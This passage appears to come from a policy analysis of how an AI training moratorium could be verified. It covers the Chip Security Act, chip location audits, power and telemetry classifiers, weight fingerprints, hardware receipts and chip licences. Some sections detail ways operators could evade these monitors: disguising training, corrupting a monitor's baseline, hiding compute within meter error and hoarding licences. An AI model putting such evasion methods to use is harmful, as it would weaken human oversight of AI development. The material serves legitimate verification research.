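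The 2025 bills would have required a report as soon as a chip left the location on its licence application, whereas the 2026 versions would require one only if the chip may have reached a destination of concern. The difference would matter a great deal to a verifier enforcing a moratorium. If an operator in Malaysia moved chips from a declared data centre to a secret one across town, the 2025 bills would have required any licence holder who found out to report it. The 2026 versions would not, as long as location checks still showed that the chips were in Malaysia.

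### Why an audit could be enough

The June amendment requires a "chip security mechanism" for every covered export. It defines the term with a list of options joined by "or", which includes periodic on-site audits or inventories. The Secretary may choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require location verification that involves physical changes to hardware. The Secretary could therefore satisfy the Act with audits alone, without requiring new hardware, firmware or software on any chip.

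The Congressional Budget Office read the March version the same way. Its *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes mechanisms "potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers".

These legal attestations are statements by companies, not the signed messages from a chip that engineers also call attestations. Under the June amendment, the statement must come from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable. The American company must certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company with its own data centre abroad could probably meet this condition without letting a landmark or an outside inspector near its equipment.

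The Secretary could still require signed pings for every exported chip. The Act would therefore allow, but not require, the government to build the system described in the previous section.

Rehman, a blogger who acknowledges having no legal training, points out that the text specifies "periodic" inspections, not random ones. With enough warning, an operator could move incriminating equipment or bring back missing chips before the auditors arrived. The objection is fair, but the wording would also allow the Secretary to require surprise visits.

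The frequency of inventories also matters. In the example from the first section, 29,000 chips need 100 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. An operator who expected one inventory a year could take the chips away after one count, complete the run and return them months before the next. Quarterly counts would be harder to evade, but 32,000 chips could finish the same run in 90 days. Even an annual count would cause smugglers more trouble, because chips sold in another country are hard to get back. They would have to show the auditors something else, such as the dummy servers that US prosecutors described in 2026.

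The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to require the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each and a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress. The office does not list site inspections among their tasks, so exporters and their customers would presumably arrange most of the audits themselves. That may be adequate for a company that fears losing its export licence, but it would work poorly for a moratorium, because the organisation counting the chips should be independent of their owner.

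The budget office also expects the private sector's compliance costs to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law counts such a mandate as expensive. That estimate covers only requests for information. It excludes the cost of the mechanisms because the law does not treat export licence conditions as mandates, so it gives little idea of what universal pings or audits would cost.

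### Supporters and critics

The sponsors' case for the Chip Security Act is about China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes its chairman, Brian Mast, as wanting confidence that exported chips do not reach the Chinese military. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that smuggled American chips power Chinese companies' AI models and that the Act would make existing export controls work better.

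Chip smuggling would also matter for a moratorium. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At the speed assumed in the first section, that many chips working together could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a week. In practice they are probably scattered among many owners, and the estimate may be wrong, but even a tenth of them would be enough for the 100-day run.

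The sponsors also present the Act as the administration's policy. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommendations for federal agencies. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said the Act advances the plan "by implementing location verification" and denying adversaries access to computing power. Huizenga said the Act supports the plan's recommendations and benefited from the administration's technical help and industry feedback. Moolenaar's description fits the 2025 bills better than the text his colleagues had just approved, which makes location verification one option among several.

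The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the original House sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he had discussed the technical questions with Nvidia representatives. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

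Foster's account gives one side of a private conversation, and he supports the bill. Nvidia's staff never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

The objection that location verification is untested is stronger. Tests have located machines whose operators cooperated, but nobody has published a large trial against operators who were trying to cheat. The objection is weak against the Act as it stood in March, though, because the Secretary could rely instead on audits and inventories, which companies have carried out for a very long time.

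Rehman complains that the Act is too slow. If the president signed it in late December 2026, the June amendment would require the Secretary's recommendations by about July 2027, proposed regulations by September and a final rule by December. The study of stronger mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, and the Secretary would have two more years to decide whether to require any of them. The original wording would have made basic location verification mandatory by about June 2027, and stronger mechanisms by the end of 2029 if the Secretary found them appropriate. The department could act before these deadlines, but the Act would not require it to.

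### The defence bill

Most bills never get out of committee, but Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets US defence policy and spending levels, every year for more than half a century. Members therefore try to attach other measures to it. Huizenga had already tried and failed to add the Chip Security Act to the previous year's version through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025).

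The second attempt has gone further. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to include the Act and two companion bills: the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. China's government denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

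The bills gained support in November, after allegations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

Tim Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, where Cotton's bill had been waiting since May 2025. On December 3, 2026, he signalled support for attaching the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three measures and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Later that morning, Huang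 told Scott's committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

The Act was not yet law on December 5. Congressional leaders had been expected to release the combined defence package that week, and both chambers still had to pass it before sending it to the president. People familiar with the negotiations said the three bills had changed only slightly, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Congress Moves Towards Tightening Restrictions on AI Chip Sales to China* (2026, in Arabic). Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the audit option survived. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports all three bills, said shortly before Huang appeared that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The versions published in 2026 would allow tagging but not require it.

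Passage looks likely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that President Trump wants more defence spending and would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill (*Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%. If the package does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the Act in the next one.

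### How far the Act would help with a moratorium

The Act would help most with the verifier's first task, locating chips, but it would leave out chips in the United States, which matter most to a moratorium on American developers. The June amendment says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to apply its requirements to those chips. OpenAI or Anthropic could fill a domestic data centre with new accelerators, and the Act would not require any of the chips to report anything. This limit makes sense in a law meant to stop chips being smuggled to China, but under a moratorium the forbidden training might take place on chips in the United States.

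The Act also only partly covers chips that are already abroad. Its main requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip that is already installed and never moves would not need a mechanism. The Secretary could still choose to verify its location. The Act does not cover chips that foreign companies design and make outside the US export system.

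A waiver could widen that gap. The Secretary may suspend the Act's requirements if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if other export powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips. The Secretary must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The waiver protects American companies from losing sales to rivals whose chips nobody tracks. But the government could then stop checking American chips just as unchecked foreign ones became common, when a moratorium would need broader coverage.

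Even for exported chips, the Act addresses diversion, not use. An approved customer in an approved country could train a model of any size, and an audit that found every chip in place would not reveal it. The study of workload verification in the original bill might have led the government to address this gap. Removing the study is a bigger loss for a moratorium than extending the deadline, which adds only six months, because the government would no longer examine how to check what the chips compute.

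Some of the remaining provisions could be useful later. The Secretary may keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and may require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory because it could help to verify a treaty. That seems right, because a verifier who starts with several years of records has fewer chips to find. The amendment also keeps the estimate of what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms at scale, which anyone designing a moratorium would want to know. Violating the Act would carry penalties because it would count as a violation of the main US export-control law.

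China would have no part in running this system. American officials might learn much from operating landmarks or auditing data centres in Malaysia, but that alone would not give Chinese officials a reason to trust the results.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would be checked before the chip could connect. If the bill applied to chips inside the United States, it would give the government a way to control their use as well as their location. It would also need something close to a kill switch, which the June amendment is worded to avoid requiring. That clause would not stop a later Congress from requiring one, but it shows how firmly the current bill's supporters have avoided the idea, even though in May 2025 they were still asking the Secretary to study ways of changing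 how smuggled chips function.

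## Recording what a chip has computed

The verifier's second task is to check what chips compute, but the later versions of the Chip Security Act leave out the study of how to do this. Engineers have been working on the problem since at least 2020 and have proposed three kinds of record: counters of a chip's activity, fingerprints of the weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) in its memory, and full accounts of how a developer trained a model.

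In the running example of a million declared chips, the records have to account for more than 97% of the chips' time to rule out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Record | Who signs it | What stays secret | What a verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters and power readings | The chip, with its private key; nobody, if the verifier owns the sensor | Code, data and weights | Roughly how much the chip computed, and whether the pattern looks like training |
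| Fingerprints of weights | The chip, running firmware that its maker has signed | The weights, until the verifier asks about them | That the chip held part of a particular model at a particular time |
| Training records | The operator, whose account has to match the chips' fingerprints | Data, code and weights, if a machine that both sides trust does the checking | How much computation and which data went into the model |

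### Counters

According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already counts its floating-point operations, instructions and memory accesses, and measures its power use and its traffic with other GPUs and the rest of the server. A verifier who trusted the totals could add them up to rule out a large training run. If all the chips at a site together performed 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, they did not complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

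At present a verifier has little reason to trust the chip's counters. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an operator who controls the software could invent readings or replay old ones recorded during permitted work. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest basis for a FLOP meter and the weakest against cheating. Their readings would be credible only if the chip signed each one inside its protected hardware, together with a fresh random number from the verifier, as in a location check.

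Even an accurate total does not show what the operations were for. A large company can perform 10²⁶ FLOP by answering customers' questions, so the verifier also has to tell training from inference.

### Telling training from inference

During inference, data pass through the model once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. After the backward pass, the chip updates the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power use dips briefly.

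Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for such differences in nine standard readings, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier, a program that sorts the readings into categories, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

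They then spent five rounds trying to defeat the classifier, using 20 families of disguise. In the last round, the attacker had a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy put the probability of training below 30%. Tactics like this evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. A new version trained on some of these tactics caught 43% to 87% of the training that used others. But the classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguises that spread training over several GPUs. Those results matter more for a moratorium, although the largest machine in the tests had eight GPUs and a forbidden run might use 29,000.

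The accuracy figure makes false alarms look like a smaller problem than they are. The classifier mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time. If a million chips did nothing but inference, the classifier would flag about 31,000 of them as training at any moment, more than the forbidden run needs. Watching for longer would remove random errors, but legitimate work that always resembles training would still be flagged.

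The result also assumes the readings are genuine. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that assumption by clamping a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. A verifier who owns the probe doesn't have to trust the chip's software or signature. From 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, they separated training, inference and non-AI computation with 97% accuracy, even for models not in the classifier's training data.

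They also tried four disguises, and the classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth hid small training updates among ordinary inference. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The classifier caught 48–88% of these recordings, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the power dip during an update raised this to at least 98%.

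The disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests slowed training by 28% to 69%. With the same slowdowns, a cheat who wanted to finish the example run in 100 days would need 40,000 to 94,000 chips instead of 29,000. A classifier that forces cheats to use more chips is useful even when it misses some of their training, because a larger diversion of chips is easier to find by other means.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. The verifier records the current a chip draws while doing the work its operator has declared, and later flags anything that looks different. On one H200 running a small model, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference,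 typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if false alarms were that frequent on every chip, a million chips would produce more than 100,000 an hour.

An operator could also corrupt the recordings of declared work that set the monitor's alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden run altogether. It gave no sign of failure, because it raised no extra alarms and still detected undisguised training. Inspectors would have to make sure that no training took place while they recorded, and then test the monitor with both disguised and undisguised training.

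An alarm from this method shows only that the chip did undeclared work. The monitor was also in alarm almost constantly during undeclared non-AI computation. Such alarms are acceptable if an agreement requires operators to declare everything, but a company that serves many models would have a lot to declare, and Kimpson tested the inference of a single model.

### How much work a power meter can miss

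A verifier might hope to avoid classification altogether by measuring a site's electricity use and subtracting what the declared work should have needed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much an operator could hide from a perfect meter. Operations do not all cost the same amount of energy. The cost depends on the numbers involved, their format, where the chip stores them and its voltage, and the operator controls all of these. The operator can do the declared work cheaply, let the verifier assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work:

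hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per declared operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues took measurements on Nvidia A100 GPUs and found that, in the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. The limit fell to 5.9% when the operator was most restricted and a verifier could repeat the declared work under known conditions.

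That is still too high for a large operator. A million chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could perform 8.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at full speed, and 5.9% of that is about 5 × 10²⁶, enough for five forbidden runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. If the A100 result carries over to other chips, power readings under the tightest conditions could rule out a 100-day run of that size only at sites with fewer than about 200,000 chips.

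### Shavit's fingerprints

Most proposals for stronger records build on Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a large language model from 2022). His scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly freezes its work and copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy contains only a part of it.
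2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint like the one used in attestation. It either stores the hash where the operator cannot change it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. For every training run, the operator keeps a transcript containing the settings, the data in the order of use, and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of all the weights. The verifier receives hashes of these.
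4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the operator has to produce the transcript of the run that led to those weights. The verifier repeats parts of the run to see whether the transcript is true.
6. If it is, the verifier reads off the total FLOP, or whatever else the rule limits.

The snapshots have to come at random times, because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one. Each snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different runs will practically never produce the same snapshot. The hash commits the operator to those numbers without revealing them. It shows only that the chip held the weights, so the verifier needs the transcript to find out where they came from.

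Shavit acknowledged that he had no reliable way to distinguish training from other scientific work done on the same chips, such as climate modelling. He concluded that some chips would have to be exempt, so the scheme could cover only the chips that an operator agreed to have monitored. In the running example, exempting 3% of a million chips would leave enough for the forbidden training run.

The 2026 classifiers might help a verifier police such exemptions, but they have not fully solved the problem of verifying what a chip has computed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list two related problems as unsolved: confirming a chip's code, and confirming where its model and data sit in memory. They expect operators to be able to evade chip-based checks until research makes substantial progress.

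### Repeating part of a training run

Repeating every training run would require as much computing power as the developers used. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) had already described an approach that needs less. The developer commits to a series of checkpoints and batches of data, and the verifier later chooses which steps to check. The verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Hardware introduces small errors, so the verifier has to allow for slight differences between the two.

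Other researchers had used the same idea to let developers prove they owned a model, and attackers soon found ways to forge the records. A forger could start from supposedly random weights that were already close to the finished model, or create artificial data that pushed the weights in a chosen direction.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, blocked both tricks by using a hash of the whole dataset to determine the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single item produces a completely different order, so a forger cannot adjust the data to reach a chosen result.

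They also found a test for false checkpoints that takes little computation. A model does unusually well on data it has just seen, but the effect fades. A verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data that supposedly came just before it. With 1% of the data, the test takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, plus the computation needed to repeat any suspicious segments.

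Most of the experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The tests detected a transcript that joined two separate runs, a series of checkpoints that did not come from training, and claims to have used data that the developer had skipped.

Secret extra data are harder to find, and a moratorium's verifier would worry about them most. The familiarity test cannot detect them, because the verifier does not know which data to test. Repeating a segment reveals them, but only if the verifier chooses a segment that contains them. If the developer added data throughout the run, a few randomly chosen segments should be enough. Choi and colleagues concede that their methods would miss a modest addition to a few segments. That weakness matters less for a limit on total FLOP than for a ban on particular data, because a developer who wants to go far over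 the limit has to hide a lot of training.

The effect grew stronger in larger models, up to a billion weights, which is encouraging. But Choi and colleagues describe their methods as rules of thumb, without a proof that they catch every forgery. As Shavit had pointed out, the verifier has a lasting advantage because the developer must commit to a transcript before learning which tests the verifier will use, and the verifier can keep some tests secret.

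### How many records to check

Random sampling works for records as it does for missing chips. If 1% of the records are false, a verifier who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. That chance is nearly the same whether there are a hundred thousand records or a hundred million. If only 0.1% are false, though, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same confidence.

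The calculation again assumes that the verifier samples from a pool containing every chip, and that it recognises every false record it checks. If it recognises only half of them, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one.

In Shavit's scheme, inspecting a chip that took part in the forbidden run finds evidence only if the chip also saved a snapshot from that run. He suggests that each chip save about one snapshot every ten days, so the chance that it saves at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. In the example, 2.9% of the chips take part, so each inspection has a 2.9% × 95% = 2.8% chance of finding evidence. The verifier would need about 110 inspections during the run for a 95% chance of finding evidence. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs a tenth as many chips, so the verifier would need about 1,100 inspections.

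Early snapshots are not evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit therefore claims only that the scheme would catch runs of at least twice the limit, and suggests that a verifier who wants to catch smaller runs set a lower threshold.

He also estimated how many inspections would be needed worldwide. A 90% chance of finding a run of 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

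### Adding up FLOP without counting any twice

Random inspections find evidence after the fact, whereas a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would record a chip's computation as it happens. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing a second processor, called the guarantee processor, into a tamper-proof enclosure with each AI chip. The guarantee processor would monitor all data entering and leaving the chip. Whenever the chip sent out a result, the guarantee processor would attach a signed record of the computation that produced it.

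Adding the receipts would give too high a total, because chips in a training run constantly exchange results. Suppose chips A and B each do 10 units of work and then combine their results. Both now hold a result that took 20 units. Each does 10 more, so each receipt shows 30, and they combine again. Adding the receipts gives 60, but the chips have done only 40 units of work. The error grows with every exchange, and after ten rounds the sum would be 20,460 units, although the true total is 200.

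To avoid double counting, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a log that lists each source of computation separately. At the second exchange, the guarantee processors can detect that both logs already include the first 10 units from each chip and count those units only once. The combined log then shows 20 units from A and 20 from B. A log with a million sources would take up about 30 MB, which is small compared with the weights of a large model.

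Receipts could also help an operator prove that no forbidden run took place. The operator would present receipts for all work and idle time at a site and show that they account for the site's full capacity. If they do, and none belongs to a run above the limit, the declared chips cannot have carried out such a run.

A developer could still bring in uncounted computation by training a model on unmonitored chips, disguising the result as ordinary training data and loading it into the monitored system, where the model's log would start at zero. Petrie and colleagues regard this as an open problem that engineers can probably solve. Another problem, Ansari points out, is that nobody has published a measurement of how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a guarantee processor. He rates this kind of FLOP metering as still needing research.

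### Split runs, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A developer might report one 100-day run as ten separate runs of ten days, each starting from the weights that the last one produced. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short code. Weights from an earlier run would fail this test. FlexHEG receipts would also reveal the split, because the earlier computation stays in the log.

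A training run divided between companies is harder to spot from any one company's records. Shavit proposes that an international verifier treat all operators as a single pool, which would require many more inspections. Rahman and Tajdari note that if a developer rents chips from several cloud companies, detection depends on each company recognising training on its own machines. Someone then has to add up the companies' totals. Receipts that travel with the weights would keep the total automatically, but only if every company's chips had guarantee processors.

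Fine-tuning means giving a finished model further training. It cannot start from random weights, so the verifier has to allow an exception and add the FLOP of the original run. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁵, the total exceeds a limit of 10²⁶ even though neither run does so alone. For a model made before the verification system existed, there may be no trustworthy record of the original run. The verifier would have to estimate its FLOP or set a separate limit on the additional training.

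LoRA, the disguise that was hardest for classifiers to detect, is a form of fine-tuning. Gargiulo and Kulp note that it limits what a developer can achieve because it changes few weights. The difficulty of detecting it is therefore a more serious problem for a ban on all training than for a limit on the largest runs.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for a classifier that separates training from inference. The model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, and a developer can do it on separate chips that never update any weights. If 80% of the computation in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP goes into producing answers, even a perfect classifier would label only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as training. The rule has to specify whether the other 80% counts, and the records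 have to link that computation to the model trained on the answers.

The classifiers have had little testing on this. The training recorded by Gargiulo and Kulp, and by Kimpson, was ordinary fine-tuning. The closest test is probably Rahman and Tajdari's, which mixed training with up to 20 times as much inference. A classifier not trained on these particular disguises still detected at least 87% of them. That suggests a verifier could often recognise chips that switch between answering and updating, but it doesn't help identify chips that only produce answers.

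A related problem is that the methods that prevent forged transcripts require the developer to commit to the data before training, but in reinforcement learning the model produces the data during training. Choi and colleagues' protocol can handle data that arrive in large batches, by fixing a new random order for each batch, but they say it does not cover reinforcement learning. The verifier would also have to check that the model produced the recorded answers.

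Guarantee processors might do better, since each answer could carry a receipt for the computation that produced it. The developer would then have a reason to strip the receipts by saving the answers and reloading them later as outside data. The verifier could refuse data without receipts, but that would exclude most of the text developers use for training.

### Proving a claim without showing the model

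Developers will not willingly hand their weights to a rival government, or even to an inspector who might leak them. Choi and colleagues leave confidentiality to later work, and their methods require the verifier to see the data, code and weights. Shavit proposed a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have examined and that has no connection to the outside world. The operator first gives the verifier only hashes, and later loads the real data and weights into the cluster. The cluster checks that the data and weights match the hashes, repeats the chosen segments, tests the model against the rule and reports to the verifier whether the model passed.

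The cluster has to reproduce the original training closely, which may be difficult if the developer used unusual or very expensive hardware. Both sides also have to trust the cluster's chips. That is easier than trusting every chip in a country, because the cluster has far fewer and neither side has to leave them in the other's sole possession.

A FlexHEG would do more of the checking on the hardware itself. Its guarantee processors could combine detailed receipts into a single signed statement that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number or how the developer used them. This works well for a FLOP limit, which a processor can check by arithmetic, but it would not work for a rule against "dangerous" models unless someone could define "dangerous" as a test that a machine can run.

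Another approach, from cryptography, is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2023, Shavit considered cryptographic proofs too slow for the largest training runs. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that an operator can pass zero-knowledge proofs of inference with little computation by using a "hollow" model.

Counters and power readings can reveal sensitive information even though they contain no code or weights. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of models, and that others have reconstructed users' text from traces of a model's internal activity. A government might therefore reasonably object to a rival's probe on its power cables. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements per second, so an agreement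 could specify a slower sensor, which would probably reveal less. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides should vet such devices thoroughly and restrict what the devices can record.

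## Limiting what a chip can be used for

Records can reveal a forbidden run, but much of the training may be over before anyone reads them. The verifier's third task is to limit what the chips can do, so that a run stops or slows down even if the developer wants to finish it. Engineers have proposed four ways to do this: licences that expire, off-switches built into the chip's circuits, limits on connections between chips, and rules that a guarantee processor enforces.

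A moratorium needs a limit that stops forbidden training runs without blocking permitted work. The limit should also fail closed, which means that a chip without valid permission stops. A mistake such as a lost key or a late licence would therefore stop lawful users' chips too.

### Operating licences

CNAS and RAND, another American think tank, both proposed operating licences in January 2024. Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues call the idea offline licensing in RAND's working paper. It is one of the paper's two mechanisms for limiting how buyers use American-designed chips, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. CNAS notes that some commercial hardware already needs a licence of this kind to run.

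Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that existing chips could receive as a firmware update:

1. The owner sends a regulator the chips' identity numbers.
2. The regulator signs a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work.
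3. When the chip starts up, or uses up its allowance, the firmware looks for a licence. It checks the signature and the chip's number, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. If the licence passes, the chip records the licence number in protected memory and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts until it finds another valid licence.

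Petrie and colleagues explain that the regulator has to withhold a licence instead of ordering a chip to stop, because the owner can block messages to the chip but cannot forge a licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. If a licence lasted 30 days instead, a chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the speed in the running example, could perform about 10²¹ FLOP on each one. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need about 96,000 licences, whether 96,000 chips use one each or 29,000 use a little over three each.

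A regulator who licenses a million chips for inference authorizes ten times that much computation every month. The meter counts cycles the same way for training and inference, so licences alone cannot stop a forbidden training run on licensed chips. They become useful once something else, such as a failed location check, gives the regulator a reason not to renew them.

How useful licences are depends on how long they last. Suppose an operator renews the licences on 29,000 chips and starts a 100-day training run the same day. The chips could complete 90% of the run before they stopped if the licences lasted 90 days, 30% if they lasted 30 days, and 1% if they lasted one day.

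Licences would also help when an operator claims to have lost chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a government might send chips to a secret data centre and report them missing. If the regulator refused to license the missing chips, other governments could worry less about whether the report was true.

Longer licences may suit existing hardware better. To stop an owner from using a licence twice, Petrie suggests recording each one in memory that the chip can write only once, but guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds of spare bits. At one bit per licence, monthly licences for five years would take 60 bits, while daily ones would take more than 1,800. The chip could avoid using up this memory by sending the regulator a new random number with each request, but that would complicate the system.

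The simplest way to defeat the system is to hoard licences. An owner with four unused 30-day licences for each chip could finish the 100-day run even after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests regulators demand signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. But lawful owners have good reasons to keep spares, because a late renewal would halt their work and, in this design, a chip loses the rest of its allowance whenever it is switched off.

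Petrie thought a robust version might take about six months to develop. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the most important security features. Foster's planned bill would probably need a mechanism of this kind.

### Off-switches throughout the chip

A firmware licence depends on one piece of code, so an attacker who gets past it has the use of the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block would control something the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. The blocks work independently:

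1. A block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises the chip's use.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that works only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then adds to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls with every operation the block permits. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. Switching off the chip also resets it to zero.

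To defeat this design, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits around them, whereas attackers of computer systems usually have to succeed only once. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. That standard suits the running example, in which the forbidden run needs 29,000 chips, although a government might spend far more.

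The random numbers also remove the need for write-once memory, which makes daily licences practical. But daily licences would require a lot of signing. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. The signing keys would have to be in constant use, which exposes them more than keeping them in a vault and taking them out once a month.

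Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy only about 0.5% of an H100. Each renewal would send about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which might worry operators who keep their data centres disconnected from the internet for security. A design flaw in the blocks could also stop a lawful user's chip from working. Because the blocks are part of the chip's circuits, nobody can add them to existing chips.

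An embedded off-switch is much harder to evade than a firmware licence, but it gives the authoriser no more information for deciding when to refuse a licence. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or types of work to future research.

### Limits on connections between chips

Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, and most permitted work does not. A regulator could therefore let small groups of chips run whatever their owners like, but stop the groups from joining. One way is to cap the bandwidth (data per second) between each group and the outside world. Another is RAND's second mechanism, the fixed set, in which a chip can work only with certain other chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends both as conditions for exporting chips.

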